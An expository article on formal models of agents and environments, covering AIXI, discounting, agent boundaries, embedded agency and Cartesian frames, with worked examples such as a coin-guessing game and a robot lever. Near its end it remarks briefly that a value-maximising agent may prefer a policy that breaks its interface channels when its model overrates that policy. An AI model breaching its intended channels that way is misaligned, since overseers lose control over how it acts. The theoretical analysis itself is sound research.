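# The agent–environment interface, and the assumption that actions and percepts are finite

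## How do formal models describe an agent interacting with an environment?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives signals from its surroundings and sends signals back, and its environment is whatever sends and receives those signals on the other side. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, and mathematical work on ideal agents both use models of this exchange. Hutter (2012) starts from a deliberately minimal definition in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where a system is anything with an input stream and an output stream, so a chess program, a thermostat and a robot with cameras all qualify. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) allow even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard to be the agent. Their framework specifies the roles of agent and environment but not how either works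 internally.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, still introduces the agent as a cybernetic system, meaning a control circuit with an input, an output and an internal state. The output changes the environment, which leads to a new input. Control theory has the same loop but calls the agent the controller and the environment the plant, which might be a boiler or an aircraft. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, credit another source, Marko's 1973 model of two-way communication, and cite Russell and Subramanian's "agent functions" for the agent itself.

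In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian described an agent by a function from the sequence of percepts so far to the next action. Their environment consists of a set of states, a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a "perceptual filter" that determines the percept from the state. They already regarded this treatment as fairly standard and cited a 1987 textbook by Genesereth and Nilsson for it. They were interested in the difference between the agent function and the program that computes it. While the program is still computing its next action, it outputs a null action, which the agent function includes like any other action.

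### Actions, percepts and histories

The agent and environment interact in cycles, numbered $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. In cycle $t$, the agent sends the environment one signal, the action $a_t$, and the environment then returns one signal, the percept $e_t$. A percept usually has two parts, an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. In a toy example from Legg and Hutter, the actions are left, right, up and down, and the percepts are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3).

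Legg and Hutter include a reward so that the agent can find out what its goal is. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and stating one in words would require the agent to understand language. They therefore add a channel with the simplest possible meaning, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog. The agent's goal in the narrow sense is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense it can be anything, because the environment determines what earns reward.

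The interface consists of two sets of possible signals, the actions $\mathcal{A}$ and the percepts $\mathcal{E}$. Most authors assume that both sets are finite, and many, including Kim and Lee (2026) in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Turn-taking is another assumption, though it matters little which side starts. Legg and Hutter have the environment send the first signal, while Kim and Lee have the agent send it.

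A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Write $h_{1:t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_te_t$ for the history up to and including cycle $t$, and $h_{<t}$ for the history before cycle $t$ begins, so that $h_{<1}$ is empty. The set of all finite histories is $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*$, where the star stands for "any number of repetitions, including none". If $\Delta\mathcal{A}$ is the set of probability distributions over actions, and $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ the set of distributions over percepts, the two parties have these types:

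$$\text{policy}\quad \pi : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^* \to \Delta\mathcal{A}, \qquad\quad \text{environment}\quad \nu : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A} \to \Delta\mathcal{E}.$$

A policy maps each history to a distribution over the next action, and $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ is the probability of action $a_t$ after history $h_{<t}$. An environment maps each history and the agent's latest action to a distribution over the next percept, with probabilities $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. A policy or environment is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action or percept, respectively.

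Both rules take the whole history as input, which makes the model general. For example, an action in cycle 3 may lower the reward in cycle 1,000 and have no visible effect in between. A policy must also be defined for histories that will never occur, such as those that follow an action it never takes.

### The probability of a history

Neither a policy nor an environment has a probability for a whole history. The policy lacks probabilities for percepts, and the environment lacks them for actions. Together they fix one for every history, by the chain rule of probability: multiply the probability of each signal given everything that came before it. Kim and Lee write $\nu^\pi$ for the resulting distribution:

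$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \pi(a_1)\,\nu(e_1\mid a_1)\;\pi(a_2\mid h_{<2})\,\nu(e_2\mid h_{<2}a_2)\cdots\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

For a fixed length $t$, these numbers add up to 1, which we can show by summing over the last percept first. With everything else fixed, only the factor $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ changes, and it sums to 1 over all percepts. Next we sum over the last action, and the factor $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ also sums to 1. This leaves the same product for length $t-1$, and repeating both steps for the remaining rounds leaves 1.

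The product also splits into two blocks, one with all the policy's factors and one with all the environment's:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar in $\nu(e_{1:2}\,\|\,a_{1:2})$ looks like a conditional probability, but it treats the actions as set from outside, so they provide no evidence about earlier percepts. Suppose an agent opens an umbrella in cycle 2 whenever it has seen rain in cycle 1. In ordinary conditioning, learning that the agent opened the umbrella makes it more likely that rain fell earlier. With the double bar, opening the umbrella does not change the probability of the earlier rain. Hutter calls an environment with this property chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on earlier actions and the current one, but never on later ones.

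This split lets an observer judge which of two candidate environments better fits a history without knowing how the agent chose its actions. The observer divides the probability of the history under the first environment by its probability under the second, and the policy's block cancels.

### Value

An agent receives a reward in every cycle, so comparing policies requires a rule for adding up the rewards. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every later cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at cycle 640, and the second agent is ahead from then on.

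The usual rule is geometric discounting. It takes a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that lies $k$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles away and for about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is the expectation of the discounted sum:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

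$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu$ is the average over all continuations of the history, weighted by $\nu^\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1 when the rewards are also in that range. The choice of $\gamma$ determines which of Legg and Hutter's two agents has the higher value. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the steady agent has value 0.9 and the explorer about 0.21, while at $\gamma = 0.999$ the explorer has the higher value, about 0.94.

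Legg and Hutter dislike this dependence. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ hardly plans beyond $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ cycles, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. For their measure of intelligence, they drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. In the 2003 article, Hutter instead stops the sum at a last cycle $m$. Discounting, bounding the total reward and stopping at $m$ all keep the sum finite.

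Value also obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which the value now is an average over the next action and percept of the immediate reward and the value that follows:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r_t+\gamma\,V^\pi_\nu(h_{1:t})\big].$$

The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the least upper bound of the values of all policies. A policy is optimal if it attains this value, and ε-optimal if its value is within ε of it.

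Most work in reinforcement learning uses narrower classes of environments. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action, so that $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\nu(e_t\mid o_{t-1}a_t)$. The last observation then contains everything from the past that matters for the future, so it is called the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the state directly. The state changes with each action, and the percept depends only on the state. Every environment can be described this way if the set of states may be infinite, because the complete history can serve as the state.

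Hutter explicitly treats the complete interaction history as the state when he relates his model to the Bellman equations. As a result, no state occurs twice in an agent's lifetime, so the agent can never return to a state and try a different action.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate the definitions with a small game. In each cycle someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong one wins nothing, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses and pays out is the environment. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2. A percept is a pair of the number of heads and the reward in dollars, so there are six conceivable percepts. Two fair coins show no head with probability 1/4, one head with probability 1/2 and two heads with probability 1/4, which gives this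 environment:

| Guess | (0 heads, $0) | (0 heads, $1) | (1 head, $0) | (1 head, $1) | (2 heads, $0) | (2 heads, $1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The printed formula in *Universal Intelligence* is more compact but needs careful reading. After a guess of 0 or 2, it gives 3/4 for a wrong guess, which is the combined probability of the two losing percepts. If 3/4 is read as the probability of each losing percept, the probabilities of all the percepts sum to 7/4. The same misreading gives a sum of 3/2 for a guess of 1.

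The expected reward of a guess is each reward times its probability, added along the row. Only the winning percept contributes:

- guess 0: $1 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$
- guess 1: $1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$
- guess 2: $1 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$

The table is the same after every history, since the coin tosses don't depend on what happened in earlier cycles. "Always guess 1" therefore has an expected reward of 1/2 in every cycle and has value 1/2 whatever the discount. No policy does better, because no guess after any history has an expected reward above 1/2. A policy that picks each guess with probability 1/3 has value 1/3.

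Under the same random policy, the player might guess 1 and see one head, then guess 0 and see two heads. The policy's block is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac19$ and the environment's block is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac18$, so by the chain rule this history has probability $\tfrac19\times\tfrac18=\tfrac1{72}$.

If the coins are biased, the best guess can change, and an intelligent player would eventually notice the bias and adapt. If each coin lands heads with probability $p$, two heads come up with probability $p^2$ and exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 2 becomes the best guess once $p$ exceeds 2/3. By symmetry, 0 is the best guess when $p$ is below 1/3. The player can learn this without giving up any reward, because the guess doesn't affect the coins and each toss reveals what all three guesses would have earned, which is more than most environments reveal.

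### Two machines and two tapes

Hutter also describes the model as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Machine $p$ is the agent and machine $q$ is the environment. They share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes its percepts on the other for the agent to read. The heads on these tapes only move forward, and the reading head always stays behind the writing head, since a symbol must be written before it can be read. Each machine also has its own work tape, on which it can move back and forth. The other machine cannot access this tape, so Hutter speaks of the machines' "secrets".

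All heads start at the beginning of their tapes, and the work tapes start empty. In cycle $k$ the agent writes its action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads that percept before cycle $k+1$ begins. Hutter encodes the signals so that no code word is the beginning of another, which shows where one signal stops and the next starts.

In this model, the agent can learn about the environment only through a single tape. The separation between the agent's work tape and the environment's is an idealisation, because a physical agent runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on.

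A deterministic agent and a deterministic environment produce exactly one sequence of actions and percepts. To add probability, the model uses a distribution over environment machines $q$. Hutter interprets this distribution as describing either an environment that behaves at random or a deterministic environment that the agent cannot identify. The probability $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is then the total probability of all machines that output the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when given the actions $a_{1:t}$. For example, a game of 100 coin tosses can be modeled as 100 random events or as a single random draw, before the first cycle, of a machine with all 100 results built in, and the player faces the same probabilities in both cases.

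So far, nothing in this description determines which machine is the agent. Abel and colleagues formalize this symmetry by defining an agent as a function from histories that end in an observation to distributions over actions, and an environment as a function from histories that end in an action to distributions over observations. If we relabel observations as actions and actions as observations, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. The coin-tossing system would then be an agent whose actions are displays of coins, and the player would be its environment.

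In Abel and colleagues' model, the agent and environment are fully symmetric because the interface contains no reward. An agent's empowerment is how far its actions can influence what it later observes, and its plasticity is how far its observations can influence what it later does. Abel and colleagues use the symmetry to prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment.

Adding reward partly breaks the symmetry between agent and environment. Each percept now includes a number that the agent should make as large as possible, while actions include no such number for the environment. Hutter, who remarked on the symmetry in 2003, writes that reward removes it "somewhat". This qualification is fair because the environment could still treat part of an action as a reward and learn from it, although the model does not require this. His reason for rewarding only the agent is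 mainly practical: humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to decide what counts as good.

### AIXI and the universal mixture

An optimal policy for the coin game depends on knowing the coins. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, acts without knowing its environment. It puts a weighted mixture of environments in the place of the unknown one and takes the action that is optimal for the mixture. In Kim and Lee's notation the mixture is $\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a countable class of environments and $w(\nu)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ before the first cycle. In the universal mixture, $\mathcal{M}$ takes in all computable environments (technically all lower semicomputable ones, whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below),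 and simpler environments weigh more. With environments in the form of programs, and with Hutter's last cycle $m$, the rule for the action in cycle $t$ fits on one line:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Here $q$ is a program that runs on a fixed universal Turing machine, a machine that can carry out any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the chance that fair coin flips would spell out the program, so every extra bit halves it. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that output the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$ when given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$. The bracket $(r_t+\dots+r_m)$ is the total reward from now until the end. Each $\sum_e$ averages over the possible percepts (up to a constant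 factor, which does not affect the choice), and each $\max_a$ selects the best action at a later step, given everything the agent will have seen by then. The $\arg\max_{a_t}$ returns the current action that maximizes the whole expression.

A mixture of two environments shows how this works. Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game are either fair or land heads nine times in ten, and each possibility has weight 1/2. With the biased coins, two heads have probability 0.81 and exactly one head has probability 0.18. Before the first toss, a guess of 2 has expected reward $(0.25+0.81)/2=0.53$ and a guess of 1 has $(0.5+0.18)/2=0.34$, so the agent guesses 2. If the toss gives one head, the weights become about 0.74 and 0.26, because this result has probability 0.5 with fair coins and 0.18 with biased ones. A guess of 1 now has an expected reward of about 0.42 and a guess of 2 about 0.40, so the agent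 switches to guessing 1. AIXI updates its weights and chooses actions in the same way, but with infinitely many environments.

In the coin game the agent only has to watch, but in other environments it may have to take an action to learn what that action does. The formula covers this case too, because the later maximisations already allow for what the agent will have learned. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that actions which reduce uncertainty help the agent get higher rewards later, so they count as valuable without any special bonus for exploration.

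AIXI is optimal only in the sense that, as *From AGI to ASI* notes, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same initial weights. It may not earn the highest reward in a particular environment. Its performance therefore depends heavily on the weights and on the choice of universal Turing machine, which fixes the program lengths. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some universal choices of weights are so bad that AIXI never learns to act optimally. Such weights can even make AIXI keep following one particular policy as long as its reward is not too small, even if a better policy exists.

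## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

Before AIXI can weigh environments, the modeler must decide which signals count as its actions and which as its percepts. The mathematics does not determine this choice, and for the same machine, the modeler can draw the boundary between agent and environment in several places.

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) offer a rule of thumb in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*: whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The boundary therefore usually lies well inside the body. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The machinery that computes the reward is also part of the environment, even if it sits in the same casing as the agent, because the agent can't set the reward at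 will. Since the rule is based on control rather than knowledge, an agent's motors count as environment even if it knows exactly how they work.

### One robot and one language model

Suppose a robot has eight motors, two for its wheels and six for the joints of its arm. Its designers can let the learning system choose motor voltages, joint targets or errands such as "go to the kitchen". Similarly, the designers of a language-model agent, in which a language model operates other software, can treat tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), tool calls or whole replies as its actions. Every percept in the table below comes with a reward.

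| Line | Actions $\mathcal{A}$ | Percepts $\mathcal{E}$ | Just outside the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: voltages | $[-24,24]^8$, one voltage per motor | position and current readings from 8 motors | motors and gears |
| Robot: joint targets | $[-\pi,\pi]^6\times[-1,1]^2$, six angles and two wheel speeds | measured angles and speeds, camera image | the controller that turns targets into voltages |
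| Robot: errands | {go to the kitchen, go to the hall, pick up the cup, wait} | {done, blocked, dropped} | route planner and grasping routine |
| Model: tokens | the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ | usually nothing; new text or an image after the last token of a turn | the program that reads the model's text |
| Model: tool calls | tap, drag, open an app, type a text | screenshot and task instruction | the phone and its apps |
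| Model: whole replies | all messages the model can send | all messages the user can send | the user |

A cycle might last a millisecond for voltages and a minute for errands. Sutton and Barto allow both, since their time steps need not cover equal amounts of real time and their actions range from motor voltages to accepting a job offer. Their rule doesn't determine which row to use, because in every row the agent can send any command in $\mathcal{A}$ but can't dictate what comes back.

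The row for tool calls follows Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, who train a language model to operate Android phones. The model writes a text $y$, which may include reasoning, and a fixed program called a parser extracts the command $\xi(y)$. Moving the line from tokens to commands therefore means adding up the probabilities of all texts that contain the same command:

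$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{y\,:\,\xi(y)=a}\pi_\theta(y\mid h).$$

If the model could write any of three reasoning texts before the same tap, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the tap has probability 0.35. If only the tap counts as the action, the reasoning is internal to the agent and does not appear in the history. If the model can reread its earlier reasoning, calculating the tap's probability also requires averaging over that hidden text. When each action is a whole reply, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes the user as the environment, whose next message may depend on the entire conversation.

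Where we draw the line also changes the values. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the discount is $\gamma=0.99$ per cycle. A reward one reply later is multiplied by 0.99 if whole replies are actions, but by $0.99^{200}$, about 0.13, if tokens are actions. Beechey and colleagues' objective has one factor $\gamma$ per command, but their learning rule also multiplies by $\gamma$ between the tokens of a command. The objective and the learning rule agree only if $\gamma=1$.

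*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that preprocessing causes a similar problem. Suppose a lamp shows red or green with equal probability, the agent earns 1 for naming the colour, and a filter turns both colours into the same grey before the policy receives the image. If the filter is part of the environment, the highest possible value is 1/2. If it is part of the agent, the percept is the coloured image and the highest possible value is 1, though the machine still scores 1/2. Jiang observes that performance guarantees can differ between such equivalent descriptions. His analysis of one learning algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

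### What every line assumes

All six rows share some idealisations. Influence passes only through the two channels, which rules out a robot's processor warming the room whose temperature the robot is measuring. The agent's computation happens outside the environment, which can't read it, slow it down or alter it. The environment is a fixed rule $\nu$ that takes actions as inputs and doesn't contain the agent that chooses them. Hutter's two machines with private work tapes have all of these assumptions built in.

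A good fit to recorded data doesn't confirm these assumptions. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in Feedback* that any joint random process of two signals can be produced by some pair of systems in a feedback loop. The proof uses the same kind of chain-rule split as the probability of a history. For example, we can call one town's hourly rain gauge readings actions and a neighbouring town's percepts, compute the conditional probabilities, and obtain a policy and an environment that reproduce the statistics exactly. But pouring water into the first town's gauge won't change the readings in the second. To find out whether a line separates an agent from something it acts on, we have to change the actions ourselves and see whether the percepts respond as $\nu$ predicts.

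### The embedded-agency objection

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the idealisations fail for any agent that is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside her environment. Alexei's only output is a controller and his only input is a screen. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than the world she has to model. She can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

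AIXI is their main example of an agent like Alexei. It is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of them can contain AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI therefore treats its policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot for ten cycles. In the first cycle, the robot can pull a lever for a reward of 1 or leave it alone for 0. In each of the other nine, "right" gives a reward of 1 and "left" gives 0. Pulling the lever also damages the processor, which then always outputs "left". The total reward is therefore 1 if the robot pulls the lever and up to 9 if it doesn't. But AIXI's formula takes the maximum over actions in every later cycle, so even with a correct model of the rewards, AIXI computes $1+9=10$ for pulling and 9 for not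 pulling, and it pulls. Its model of the environment is correct, since "right" would still give a reward of 1 if the robot chose it. The error is that the formula assumes AIXI will choose the best action in later cycles, when the damaged processor can only output "left".

The claim that AIXI can't represent damage to itself needs some qualification. AIXI can't represent that its next action will come from something other than its formula, but it can represent a broken wheel, because the wheel is on the environment's side of the line. It can also represent an interaction that stops, because lower semicomputable environments may leave some probability unassigned. It can even imitate the damaged processor with an environment in which every action gives zero reward once the lever is down. The robot could never distinguish this environment from the true one by experience, because it never takes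 the action "right" again. But the extra clause about the lever makes the environment's program longer, so it typically starts with less weight.

### What happens if AIXI also models its actions?

The obvious remedy is to treat actions and percepts alike. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies a universal mixture to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ and predicts the next percept by ordinary conditioning on everything so far, including the latest action. A hypothesis in AIXI gains weight only by predicting percepts well, whereas in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting actions well, even if it predicts percepts poorly.

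They test this on an environment where each percept repeats the action, a single bit. Building on earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they prove that joint AIXI's predictor fails on some infinite sequence of actions. The probability it assigns to the correct percept repeatedly falls below a fixed level less than 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole correct percept sequence tends to 0. AIXI's mixture keeps the latter probability above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment has positive weight in the mixture and always predicts the correct percept.

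Normalising the universal mixture removes the failure. The mixture leaves some probability unassigned at each step, and normalisation rescales the next-symbol probabilities so that they sum to 1. The probability of the correct percept then tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions. The question is still open for random environments.

The negative result is limited because an adversary picks the damaging actions. Joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. Their theorems also cover only prediction. Joint AIXI still maximises over all its later actions, so it would make the same mistake with the lever.

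### Cartesian frames

Another approach drops the assumption that there is one correct boundary. Scott Garrabrant proposed Cartesian frames in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented them to philosophers. A frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. It has no built-in channels or time steps, and an option can be an entire policy. The table below adapts an example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, in which the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and a meteor may destroy the earth before the agent is born.

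| Agent's option | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

We can now read the agent's outputs and inputs off the table. An agent controls a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The agent controls whether there is an umbrella if the table has no meteor column, but controls nothing if it does, because then no row guarantees an umbrella. An agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, some row matches the first wherever the fact is true and the second wherever it is false. "Carry only in rain" combines "always carry" and "never carry" in this way, so the agent observes rain.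 If we delete the last two rows, it no longer does.

It follows that an agent can't observe what it controls. To observe whether it has an umbrella, the agent would need a row that leads to the same world as "never carry" whenever it has an umbrella, and the same world as "always carry" whenever it doesn't. These requirements are contradictory in every column where the agent exists.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can be treated as an operation on a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's. Suppose a robot's wheels can take it to the kitchen or the hall, its arm can grip or release, and the floor can be wet or dry. If the agent is the whole robot, the table has four rows and two columns. If the agent is only the wheels, the table has two rows and four columns, because the arm is now part of the environment. Both tables contain the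 same eight worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a choice from the agent to the environment externalising, and the reverse internalising.

Frames can also represent the broken processor. The options "pull, then go right" and "pull, then go left" lead to the same world, in which the lever is down and the robot goes left. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one option, so the damage leaves the robot with fewer options. But the modeller must know about the damage to fill in the table correctly. The theory covers what an agent could do. A learning agent would also need probabilities over environments, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to further work.

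### Predicting one's own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps learning at the centre. Its agents hold beliefs about universes instead of environments. A universe $\rho$ is a rule that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so each hypothesis includes a hypothesis about the agent. When the agent considers an action $a_t$, it conditions on it as on any other piece of evidence:

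$$P(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_\rho w(\rho\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\rho\mid h_{<t}a_t)\propto w(\rho)\,\rho(h_{<t}a_t).$$

The agent then compares the expected rewards of its possible actions, acts, and updates on both the action and the percept that follows. The main difference from AIXI is that the action itself can change the weights or provide evidence about other parts of the universe.

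This matters when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent gives weight 1/2 to a universe where both players always make the same choice and 1/2 to one where they choose independently. In both universes, each player cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75$, for an expected reward of 2.25. If it defects, that probability is 0.25 and the expected reward is 2, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as an outside intervention uses probability 0.5 either way, so it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and it defects. Decision theorists call the first way of reasoning evidential and the second causal, and they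 disagree about which is rational.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that predicts its own actions can't condition on an action it is certain not to take, because the conditional probability is 0/0. A universal mixture avoids this by giving every finite sequence some positive probability, though its estimates for actions the agent almost never takes may rest on very little experience.

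A harder requirement is the "grain of truth", which means that the true universe must be among the hypotheses. Otherwise, the guarantee that predictions converge doesn't apply. The class of computable universes is too small because the true universe contains the agent, which is itself computing a mixture over all the hypotheses. The framework therefore uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because some reflective oracle is limit computable. They add that the resulting agents still have unlimited computation, so it is unclear how these agents would treat improvements to themselves.

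Whether the agent pulls the lever depends on how it plans. If it maximises over all later actions, it still expects 10 from pulling. If it looks only one step ahead and uses predictions of its own later actions, as the related agent Self-AIXI does, it can choose correctly. Once it expects to go left after pulling and right otherwise, it computes 1 for pulling and 9 for not pulling. It could learn this without pulling the lever, by watching a similar robot get stuck, because in a universe model evidence about a similar robot can also be evidence about the agent itself.

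### Is agency relative to a frame?

Cartesian frames treat the line between agent and environment as a way of looking at the world. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's commitments. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition requires an arbitrary choice: where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to use, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without a restriction on which goals count, for example, a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could count as having the goal of setting 20 degrees.

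Their thermostat is a good test case for the claim about boundaries. We can draw the agent's boundary around the control box, so that the action is switching the heating on or off, or around the box and furnace together, so that it is giving off heat. These are different agents with different action sets, which supports the claim. Both descriptions must still predict the same room temperature after someone opens a window.

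If the boundary is fixed at the box, cooling the sensor turns the heating on with a working thermostat but has no effect with one whose output never changes. Observers who disagree about whether to call this adaptation must still agree about the response. So for goals and adaptation, the argument mainly shows that we need a convention for using the words. Some systems might also fail one of the four conditions under every reasonable choice of frame, so the argument doesn't show that every verdict varies from frame to frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

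### When the line is only approximate

For a physical agent the line is always approximate, but we can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that in each cycle, if nothing has gone wrong so far, there is a probability of at most $\delta$ that something bypasses the two channels, such as damage to the processor. Until that happens, the model and reality produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Afterwards each reward, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, can be off by at most 1. Adding up these errors with their discount weights, the model's value for a policy is wrong by at most

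$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big[1-(1-\delta)^{k+1}\big]=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

For $\delta=0.001$, this is about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.95$ and about 0.5 at $\gamma=0.999$. This leak is harmless if the agent plans 20 cycles ahead, but it can ruin the estimates of an agent that plans 1,000 cycles ahead.

If the bound holds for every policy the agent could choose, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the best real one by at most twice this error. A chess program that can only make moves on a board plausibly meets this condition. The robot with the lever doesn't, because $\delta$ depends on the policy and is 1 in the first cycle if the policy is to pull the lever. The interface model can be trusted to compare policies that leave the channels intact, over horizons well below $1/\delta$ cycles, but not to identify which policies those are. An agent that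 maximises value in the model will prefer a policy that breaks the channels whenever the model overestimates its value by enough.

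## Why do the models assume finitely many actions and percepts?

Anyone modelling an agent and its environment must decide how many different signals can pass between them. In Assumption 6 of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumes that the sets of percepts and actions are finite, that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum $r_{max}$, and that the agent lives for a finite number of cycles $m$. He says he makes these assumptions to avoid "cumbersome convergence and existence considerations".

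### The reason for each condition

Finite percepts and bounded rewards both help ensure that a policy's value exists. This value is an average over percepts, which may not exist if there are infinitely many. For example, suppose the environment tosses a fair coin until the first head and gives a reward of $2^k$ if that takes $k$ tosses. Each $k$ then adds $2^{-k}\times 2^k=1$ to the expected reward, so the sum grows without limit.

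Either bounded rewards or a finite percept set rules this out. If the environment gives a reward of 1 when $k$ is even and 0 when it is odd, there are still infinitely many percepts, but the expected reward is $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac13$. Each percept includes a reward, so a finite percept set allows only finitely many rewards, and one of them is the largest. Hutter notes that either condition is enough for the expectations to exist, though some results need both.

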